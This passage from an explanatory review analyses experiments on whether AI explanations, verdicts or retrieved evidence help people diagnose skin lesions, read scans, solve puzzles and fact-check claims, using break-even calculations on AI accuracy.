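Deciding whether people should have the AI's help at all requires a separate calculation. The next table applies the measured gains and losses to AIs of different accuracy and compares the results with those of unaided people.

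| Share of cases the AI gets right | Prediction and confidence | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 80% | +4.0 | +6.5 |
| 90% | +6.3 | +10.0 |

The plain prediction starts to help at an AI accuracy of about 63%, and the explained one at about 61%. Below 57.5%, the plain prediction is better than the explained one, but people would do better without either. So on these figures, the plain prediction is never the best choice for laypeople, even though it causes less overreliance than the explained one at every level of accuracy.

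That conclusion is surprising for a study with "double-edged sword" in its title, and it depends on uncertain numbers. Each participant saw only two photographs on which the AI was wrong, so the estimate of *h* is imprecise. In the team's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants, the extra loss is 4.8 points rather than 6.5, with an interval from 0.3 to 9.3. If the extra loss were 9.3 points and the extra gain stayed the same, the break-even point would be 66%, still well below the AI's accuracy in the study.

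People may also respond differently to a more or less accurate AI, so the calculation is most reliable for AIs about as accurate as the one in the study.

In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the study's senior researchers, says that laypeople improved because they relied on the model more, and that this helped because the team had trained a very good one.

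### The same test on medical students

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues asked 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose 15 real cases each. The students gave a probability for each possible diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-4 and then revised their probabilities. Their pay depended on how close the probabilities came to the truth. The advice was a single diagnosis for some students and a set of probabilities for others, and half of each group also saw an explanation. The advice was right 73.4% of the time.

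Adding explanations raised users' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the advice was wrong. Explanations therefore help on balance if the advice is right more than about 52% of the time (4.6/8.9). GPT-4's advice was right far more often than that, so the explanations helped overall.

The paper reports a net benefit of 3.2 points, which seems to be a mistake. The gain on correct advice alone is 0.734 × 4.3, or about 3.2 points. Subtracting the loss on wrong advice, 0.266 × 4.6 or about 1.2 points, leaves a net benefit of about 1.9 points.

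To see why the effect went both ways, the team calculated how reliable an adviser would have to be to justify the students' changes of mind. When explained advice was correct, students revised their probabilities as if the AI were right 88% of the time; when it was wrong, the figure was 79%. The AI was actually right 73.4% of the time, so students gave too much weight to both correct and wrong advice, though somewhat less to the wrong advice. Before reading the advice, they had underestimated by 23% how persuasive an explained recommendation would be.

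Khanna and colleagues emphasise the danger to students who had little idea of the diagnosis beforehand. These students lost 14.4 points when the AI's explained advice was wrong and gained 13.8 when it was correct, a benefit the researchers call modest. But correct advice was almost three times as common, and weighting the two figures by how often each occurred gives a net gain of 6.3 points. Students who were already confident barely changed their answers either way, so the students most exposed to the AI's errors also benefited most from its advice.

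A designer doesn't have to explain every verdict. If the AI's confidence is well calibrated, it gives *p* for each case, so the screen could show an explanation only where *p* is above the break-even point. Khanna and colleagues estimate that a policy of this kind, or one that reserves explanations for less skilled users, would be worth 25–40% more than explaining everything.

That figure comes from a calculation rather than a trial. On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated AI is always at least 50% sure of its verdict, so a threshold of 52% or 57.5% would hide very few explanations. Users might also work out that a missing explanation means the AI is unsure. That could be useful as a rough confidence signal, but it would change how users respond, and the threshold depends on those responses.

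### Why physicians did best with the plain prediction

Xu, Hu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. The physicians saw photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses in a text box that autocompleted from a list of 445 skin diseases. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs. Without its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time.

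The AI's help added 21.5 points on average. The plain prediction added the most this time, at 25.8 points, and the written explanation added the least, at 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.268), and its interval runs from a 21-point advantage for the plain prediction to a 4-point advantage for the explanation. Several accounts of the study still present it as a finding that clinicians do best without explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same gains for the published version and notes that the difference isn't significant.

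Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. The lead author, Xuhai Xu, attributes this to how physicians use an explanation. Xu says in Zewe's article that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against their training, while a layperson may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

Physicians may also have lost less accuracy to wrong predictions because they started with very few correct answers. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy on the AI's errors probably wasn't high enough to fall by 15 or 20 points, as the laypeople's did.

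To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the team gave the same photographs to 320 medical students and found that they deferred to the AI more than physicians did. The team classed people as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, but poor diagnosticians can also meet this definition without deferring. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of misdiagnosing all two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. The comparison therefore shows that physicians were better at the task than students, but it is weak evidence that they were better at resisting bad advice.

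The physicians' larger problem was that they rejected good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, compared with 79% for the AI. On close to half of all photographs, the AI was right and the physician's first choice was wrong. Even the physicians' full list of three diagnoses included the right one only about 60% of the time. A display that simply persuaded them to accept the prediction would have made their diagnoses much more accurate.

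If the written explanations really did reduce the benefit, they must have done so by making physicians less willing to accept correct predictions, since wrong predictions made so little difference. Physicians may have rejected correct diagnoses because the reasons given for them were weak. The explanations seldom included invented symptoms, but they often relied on signs that were ambiguous or only partly visible, which physicians, unlike laypeople, can recognize as weak evidence.

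Written explanations did have one advantage for physicians, whose confidence became a much better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could help a physician decide when to refer a patient to a specialist, though it doesn't make the first diagnosis more accurate.

Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists used an AI both with and without explanations. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the prediction alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Explanations improved the scores of 34 dermatologists, but lowered those of 20 and made no difference for 22. These results don't support a simple rule that experts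 should get only predictions and laypeople should get explanations.

### Persuasiveness is not accuracy

Among laypeople, the quality of the written explanations mattered surprisingly little. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation in the mole study for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people still did about 12 points better with a written explanation than with a heat map, and 9 points better than with similar photographs. A poor explanation of a correct verdict can raise accuracy just as a good one does, by getting people to accept the verdict.

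Explanations also make wrong verdicts more convincing. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. Its explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other, which is a real warning sign of melanoma and was roughly true of the photograph. People without medical training couldn't have known that the sign wasn't decisive here. Xu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more tentative explanation might have misled fewer people.

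*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasiveness directly by keeping the verdict the same and changing only how strongly the text argued for it. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether an adult's income was above a threshold, using details such as age and education, and the other half predicted whether a secondary school student had passed a course. GPT-4o supplied the predictions, which were right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations were all about the same length.

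People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme version had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. The team had expected more persuasive text to make people follow the AI more and so become less accurate, but neither happened quite as expected. An ordinary explanation may already have most of the persuasive effect that a text can have in this kind of task.

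Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four displays, but the experiment could have missed a small change. If an explanation made people follow a 70%-accurate AI on 5 more cases in every hundred, regardless of whether the AI was right, they would on average gain 3.5 correct decisions and lose 1.5, a net improvement of 2 percentage points. Each display had 80 people making 20 decisions, which gives a margin of error of at least 3 points on the difference between two displays.

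Marusich and colleagues found that people who saw only a prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, people followed wrong predictions more often than before, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. The team hadn't planned this analysis. If the result holds up, explanations made people somewhat worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. About 31% of people given the neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those given either persuasive version, although that difference could be due to chance.

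Participants in this experiment learned the correct answer after every case. Berger and colleagues had found signs that explanations help people who get such feedback, but 20 cases with feedback did not make the explanations useful here. Participants who saw the extremely persuasive version also took much longer to decide than the others, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

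Some of an explanation's effect may come from the mere presence of text. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with a placebo, a text that looked like an explanation but contained no real reasons, and found that the placebo accounted for the rise in confidence. The judges were language models, so the result can't be applied directly to people. But a placebo would also be useful in experiments with people, because it would show how much of an explanation's effect depends on its content.

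### Which mistakes an explanation adds

Explanations can also affect some kinds of verdict more than others. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 pass-or-reject decisions on 48 proposals submitted to a competition for projects with a social purpose. According to Harvard D3, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community volunteers. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from GPT-4, and some saw the same recommendations with written reasons.

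Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations than those who worked alone, especially when the AI recommended rejection. In the 2025 version of the paper, evaluators with AI help made better decisions than those who worked alone, whether they saw only the AI's recommendation or also its reasons. Seeing the reasons made evaluators follow the AI more but did not further improve their decisions.

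The newest version is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons led evaluators to accept more of the AI's mistaken rejections, and so to turn down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have passed. The number of evaluators is the same in both versions, so the change probably comes from a new analysis rather than new data. In both versions, reasons increased compliance without improving decisions compared with a bare recommendation. It is less certain whether explained advice is better than no advice, because that result changed between versions.

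The ground truth is also open to question, because it is the panel's judgement rather than the projects' outcomes. An evaluator who rejected a proposal the panel liked may occasionally have been right.

Still, a mistaken rejection is usually the more serious error at this stage. Later judges can turn down a weak proposal that passes, but a good one that the first evaluators reject may never get a second look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations prevent 10 mistaken passes and cause 6 mistaken rejections. Accuracy goes up, but if a mistaken pass does one unit of harm and a mistaken rejection does three, the explanations prevent 10 units of harm and cause 18. The break-even formula also works here if *g* and *h* measure harm instead of percentage points.

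### What more overreliance implies

In the mole study and the medical-student experiment, explanations increased both overreliance and accuracy. Both can rise together because overreliance concerns only the cases where the AI is wrong.

Suppose an explanation has no effect on people's ability to spot errors and simply persuades them to give up a share *f* of their disagreements with the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. Let *A* be their accuracy with the bare verdict. Giving up disagreements with a right AI adds *fp*(1 − *R*) to their accuracy, while giving up correct answers when the AI is wrong costs *f*(1 − *p*)*W*. Since *A* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*W*, the difference between the two is *f*(*p* − *A*), and

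new accuracy = *A* + *f*(*p* − *A*)

Pure persuasion therefore moves people's accuracy part of the way toward the AI's, and it increases overreliance whether their accuracy rises or falls. For example, if people score 70% with the bare verdict and the AI scores 80%, an explanation that removes half of their disagreements with the AI raises their score to 75%. If they score 90% with the bare verdict, the same explanation lowers their score to 85%.

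The laypeople judging moles fit the first case. Assuming everyone started from the average unaided score, they reached about 74.5% with the plain prediction and about 77.4% with the written explanation, which closed roughly a third of the remaining gap to the AI's 83.3%. The people who classified birds in the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues were in the opposite position, scoring 90% with AI advice while the AI alone scored 73%. An explanation that led them to give up a third of their disagreements with the AI would have lowered their score by almost 6 points.

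So before worrying about overreliance, a designer should find out whether people who see only the verdict are more or less accurate than the AI. If they are less accurate, a persuasive explanation will probably help them, but it can't make them more accurate than the AI, and letting the AI decide would help more where that is allowed. If they are more accurate, persuasion can only make them less so, and an explanation is worth adding only if people can check it well enough to catch errors they would otherwise have missed.

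## When an explanation lets people catch the AI's errors

A person who sees only a verdict usually has to work out the answer themselves to find out whether it is right. An explanation can save them that work if it is easier to check than the problem is to solve. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help with individual decisions only to the extent that they make the answer easier to verify. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

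1. To beat the AI, a person has to reject some of its wrong answers without rejecting as many right ones.
2. A bare verdict looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so a person who doesn't solve the problem can only trust it or ignore it.
3. An explanation improves that choice only if it helps the person determine whether this particular answer is correct.
4. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which usually doesn't settle whether the answer is correct.

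If all four are true, most explanations won't help people beat the AI. The fourth is the most disputable, because one might expect a wrong answer to come with visibly bad reasons. Fok and Weld reply that an AI can give a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong answer. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, which a person who notices the flaw may then reject. Even someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

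For a single decision, it therefore hardly matters whether an explanation matches how the model reached its answer. A mathematical proof is just as convincing if the AI guessed the answer and found the proof afterwards, as long as the reader can follow it.

### What makes an answer checkable

Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out and marks a path. Finding the path might mean exploring dozens of dead ends, but anyone can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. A clear path confirms the AI's answer, but the answer could still be right if the path is blocked, because there may be another way out.

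People can check the explanation for the maze because they know the rule that connects it to the answer, which is that a path can't cross a wall. When the explanation is a written reason for calling a mole malignant, a layperson can see that the mole is lopsided but not whether that makes it cancer. A dermatologist knows more of the rules for moles and may be able to check an explanation that a layperson can't.

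Explanations in the same format can let people check an AI's answer to one question but not to another. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, people can confirm the answer. But if it highlights a reviewer's praise for a film's special effects, people still can't tell whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. For some questions, no explanation could be conclusive. Whether a defendant will be rearrested, for example, depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

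A small change to the question can also make an explanation useless. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. A path to the AI's choice shows that people can reach that exit, but gives no information about the other two. Fok and Weld predict that people would beat the AI only if it marked the shortest path to all three, so that they could compare lengths. They didn't test this, and in a maze with loops people would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

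In the team-accuracy formula, perfect checking would raise *R* to 100% and make *W* equal to people's own accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who can always tell when the AI is right would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% if they are right 80% of the time alone, and 55% if they are right 50% of the time alone. Even a poor AI is slightly useful if people can check its answers, whereas a persuasive explanation can only move people towards the AI's own accuracy. But people who know an answer is wrong still have to find the right one, unless there are only two options.

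To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that people could check the explanations in five of them, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either the AI alone or people alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not beat both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when shown only the AI's verdict and a confidence score. All 29 results fit the argument, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

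### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an explanation even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer, though not necessarily consciously. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to stop relying on the AI. The team thought this explained why so many earlier experiments had found no benefit from explanations.

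Five experiments tested the idea with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was generally right 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, its path went through a wall. Marking the path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") worked no better than the verdict alone, even in the largest mazes.

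In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall. Nobody in that group followed the AI's wrong answers, but the group had only 15 people. Overreliance also fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the final experiment, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 19 percentage points more for a marked path than for written directions.

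A simple rule captures this trade-off. Checking pays when

chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals and corrects the error × value of the correction > effort of checking

Suppose a person earns 50 cents for each correct maze and uses an AI that is wrong 20% of the time. If checking would reveal and correct 90% of the AI's errors (an assumed figure), each check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9 cents. Most of the experiments paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so at that rate a check is worthwhile if it takes up to 27 seconds. Tracing a marked line might take 15 seconds and following written directions two minutes, so only checking the line is worthwhile. With a 1-cent bonus, the limit falls to about half a second, and neither check is worthwhile.

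Under this rule, people also have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, the same person should spend less than three seconds on a check. This needn't be a problem when the person checking is also the one harmed by the errors. But a doctor with a full waiting room has to do the checking, while a missed diagnosis mostly harms the patient, so the doctor may check less than the patient would want. The rule somewhat overstates the value of checking, because it leaves out the chance that a check leads someone to abandon a right answer.

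The maze experiments are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the team varied that effort while keeping the task the same. But the experiments were unusually favourable to explanations, since every wrong answer came with a line through a wall. Most real explanations contain no such obvious sign of an error.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on two tasks closer to ordinary reasoning. Their participants were science and engineering students who earned money for each correct answer.

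In the first task, a visual puzzle, people chose which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's verdict, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
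| After the verdict | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's verdict, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't make them any more accurate. When the AI was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation, so it didn't help them catch the AI's errors. However, they had already answered twice before seeing it and may have been reluctant to change their answer again.

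A second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 100 people only one display and one chance to answer. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. People scored 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Scores did not differ significantly whether people saw the AI's verdict alone or with a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities. People corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw written explanations and 37.5% when they saw a probability for each option, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

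With only 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. The displays also differed in more than their format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, wrote the explanations, while DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, produced the heat maps and probabilities. The group that saw only verdicts got half of them from each model. The team also chose the ten puzzles separately for each display to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%.

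The second task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Another 80 students, again 20 per group, answered ten questions with four options each. ChatGPT-5 supplied the verdicts, and six of them were right.

| Display | Followed right verdicts | Corrected wrong verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
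| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised both *R* and *W*. Persuasion alone would have lowered *W*, and it couldn't have raised people's accuracy above the AI's 60%. So at least some of the time, people must have used the explanations to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

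The experiment had no unaided group, so it doesn't strictly establish complementarity. But people who saw only the verdict scored 48.5%, and it would be surprising if similar students had reached 72.5% without help. A more serious limitation is that the AI was wrong on just four questions. The increase from 27.5% to 47.5% is 16 more correct answers out of 80, and it could depend on how the explanations for those four questions happened to turn out. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrected errors as for accuracy, probably a copying mistake, so the strength of the evidence for corrected errors alone is unclear.

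The researchers suggest that written explanations suit LSAT questions because both are in words, while a reader has to translate a description of a visual puzzle back into shapes. That would also explain why written directions failed in the mazes. But the puzzle and LSAT explanations came from different models with different instructions. The team asked Claude to explain its best choice for each puzzle, and asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every LSAT option and how it related to the argument.

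This second difference may matter more than the first. An LSAT question asks which option is best, so it resembles the maze with three exits, where people need to know about all the exits. A reason for the AI's choice might sound fine until the reader sees that another option fits the argument better. A simple test would be to give one group the model's comments on every option and another group only its comment on the option it chose.

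### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Experts should be able to check more, since they know more of the rules that connect reasons to answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who averaged almost 14 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, typing in the diagnosis rather than choosing from a list.

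One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In one case, a woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body. The step-by-step output reviewed the symptoms, the scans and the history of the eye, and concluded that a melanoma of the eye had spread. It also listed the removal of the eye under "pathological confirmation", but a radiologist rereading the case description could see that it gave no laboratory result.

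| Format | AI's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. It also beat the brief diagnosis by 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

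Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when the AI gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only a brief diagnosis, so the reasoning helped them recognise errors only in comparison with the list of five. The researchers conclude that it helped because radiologists could check it. LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), an announcement of the study, likewise presents the format as making physicians more likely to recognise errors.

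Part of the advantage came from more accurate AI diagnoses. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about nine times in ten, so the extra one could account for as much as 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the brief diagnosis, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. That comparison used fewer cases, so there may still be a real benefit.

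Another result suggests that the radiologists didn't rely much on the AI's reasoning to judge its diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right, they accepted it 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if the reasoning contained errors. They may have missed the errors, or they may have recognised the right diagnosis and ignored the reasons for it. The experiment measured what they decided, not what they checked, so we can't tell which happened.

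The AI alone did better than any of the groups. The radiologists therefore didn't achieve complementarity, even with the format that helped them most.

### Where the argument falls short

Explanations can be useful even when they don't help people verify the answer, contrary to the strict version of Fok and Weld's claim. In the mole study, explanations that laypeople couldn't check still made them more accurate, because the explanations led them to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped radiologists in a similar way. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can do this, but they doubt that such explanations can help people outperform the AI, and neither study contradicts that.

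The LSAT experiment is harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's account. They had classed written reasons for LSAT answers as uncheckable, based on an experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). Cohen and colleagues reused its expert explanations, and people who read them scored 55.5%, below the AI's 60%, as Fok and Weld would expect. But people who read the language model's explanations of the same questions beat the AI by 12.5 points. Whether people can check an answer therefore seems to depend on the particular explanation as well as the type of question.

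The argument also doesn't predict how badly the list of five diagnoses did. If comments on every option helped people with the LSAT, a justification for each diagnosis should have helped radiologists compare them. But when the AI's first suggestion was wrong, they followed it most of the time, even though the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of those seven cases. In the other four it wasn't on the list at all, while an LSAT question always includes the right option. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five can look complete and discourage people from considering anything else. That could explain the errors in the four cases where the right diagnosis was missing, but not in the three where it was second.

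The argument would be circular if researchers called an explanation checkable whenever it turned out to help. To avoid this, they would have to measure checkability beforehand. They could plant errors in some explanations, measure how many people find and how long they take, and then test whether these results predict accuracy in a separate group. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest to such a test, because they predicted before running their comparison that written directions would work less well than a marked line.

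## Showing the evidence without the verdict

A designer can also leave the verdict out and show people the material the AI found, such as quotations from web pages or a patient's test results. People can't copy a verdict they haven't seen, so this might prevent overreliance. But they then have to draw the conclusion themselves, and they may get it wrong in cases where the AI was right.

### Early experiments

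Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. In one experiment, a simulated AI recommended a meal and gave a reason. In another, people saw only the reason, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and had to work out the answer themselves. Both kinds of help led to better choices than no help. But when later asked a new question about the same fact, only people who had seen the reason alone did better than people who had received no help, which showed that they had learned from it.

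The simulated AI was always right, so these experiments couldn't show what happens when an AI is wrong. Si and colleagues tested this case with claims that other workers had written to fool fact-checkers. One group read ten Wikipedia passages that a search system had retrieved, another read a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages, and a third read both. ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

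| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both | 87% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with the passages (73%) as with the explanation (74%), but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and only one minute with the explanation. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the explanation than with the passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong. Under the break-even rule from the mole study, the explanation is the better display if the AI is right more than 19/27, or about 70%, of the time. That figure is rough because each group had only 16 people.

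### Ten groups at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues ran a much larger test, aimed at improving the accuracy of the human ratings that developers rely on to train and evaluate chatbots. Their fact-checking AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, while online workers averaged 75.1%. Taking the majority answer of several workers raised the human score to 80.6%.

The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of the sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the workers' majority answer was right on 71.3%. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI (selective automation) raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

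The team then tested whether the same AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. The team recruited ten separate groups of about 72 people each, and everyone could search the web. The table shows what each group saw and how it did compared with the group that had no AI.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
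| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Search results, evidence, explanation and verdict | 86% | worse |
| All of these with confidence | 84% | worse |
| Other selections without a verdict (two groups) | better | no clear change |
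| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

The search results consisted of the AI's queries, links to the pages it found, and short extracts from those pages. The AI picked which quotations from those extracts were shown as evidence.

Evidence was the only display that clearly improved overall accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from about 67% to 73.3%. (A chart in the paper gives 69.3% for the unaided group, but that doesn't fit the group's scores of 71.3% and 61.5%, which average 67.4%.) The fuller displays helped more when the AI was right, but they lowered accuracy so much when it was wrong that they had no clear overall benefit.

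The overall gain from showing evidence is somewhat uncertain. Its *p*-value was 0.023, but the team compared nine displays with the unaided group, so one such result by chance is fairly likely. The gain was also not statistically significantly larger than that from six of the other eight displays. The experiment found that evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong, but the margin of error was roughly 8 points, so it could have missed a real drop of several points. The harm from the fuller displays is much better established, with *p*-values below 0.001 for the two that combined an explanation with a verdict.

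The AI can find the right page and then misread it, so showing the evidence might help even when the AI is wrong. A person who sees only the quotation may read it correctly, but may accept the misreading if they also see the AI's explanation.

None of the displays saved time. People took longer with every one of them than they did alone, and longest with search results only.

### How the AI's accuracy decides between evidence and a verdict

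Jain and colleagues tested these displays in conditions where a verdict was least useful. People shown the evidence, an explanation and a verdict together scored 86% when the AI was right and 69.8% overall, which implies about 45% when it was wrong. Compared with evidence alone, adding the explanation and verdict raised accuracy by 6.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 points when it was wrong. If these effects held in other settings, the fuller display would do better than evidence alone only when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time (19/25.7).

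That is close to the 70% from the experiment by Si and colleagues, which used a different AI and different claims. Both figures are imprecise, but they suggest that showing the evidence without the verdict is better when the AI is right 60% of the time and worse when it is right 90% of the time.

The next table applies the measured scores to AIs of different accuracy.

| Share of cases the AI gets right | People alone | With evidence | With evidence, explanation and verdict | AI alone |
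|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 69% | 75% | 76% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

People would probably do better than this in the last row, because sentences that are easy for the AI tend to be easier for people too. But Jain and colleagues did find the predicted reversal, with some of the fuller displays beating evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

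The table also shows that once the AI is right more than about 76% of the time, it does better alone than people do with either display. So in nearly all the cases where adding the verdict would help people, letting the AI decide would be more accurate still. If an organisation can let the AI decide those cases, evidence looks like the better display for the doubtful ones that remain. If a person must make every decision, as a judge must, then judging by the same figures, it seems better to show evidence when the AI is doubtful and a verdict with its explanation when it is confident.

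Jain and colleagues later tried matching the display to the AI's confidence in this way. This did no better than a single display, probably because their system already left the confident cases to the AI.

### What practice and pay changed

To see how accurate the whole system could be, the team collected more ratings from people who saw evidence and took the majority answer on each doubtful sentence. The majority was right on 84.5% of them. Using these answers for the doubtful sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people judged the doubtful sentences.

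Some of that two-point gain may have come from practice. The 91.3% came from a round that the team opened to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. Practice made a large difference. In a later wave, unaided people averaged 74.1% on the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% earlier, a slightly bigger improvement than evidence had produced. Their average was also close to the 75.1% that individuals with evidence reached in the round that produced the 91.3%.

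The later wave allows a fairer comparison because its groups worked at the same time.

| Who judged the doubtful sentences in the later wave | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone | 90.3% |
| People with evidence | 90.5% |
| People with the AI's full output | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a clear difference to these practised raters, and the full output lowered their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Perhaps they had become good enough at searching that the AI's quotations added little to what they would have found anyway. If so, evidence is most useful to newcomers to a task, and a designer who tests it only on them will overestimate its value to permanent staff.

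Paying people to be accurate also reduced the benefit. The team offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. People offered the bonus scored 68.9% alone and 72.4% with evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. The verdict and explanation still made them much less accurate when the AI was wrong.

### Information for trauma teams

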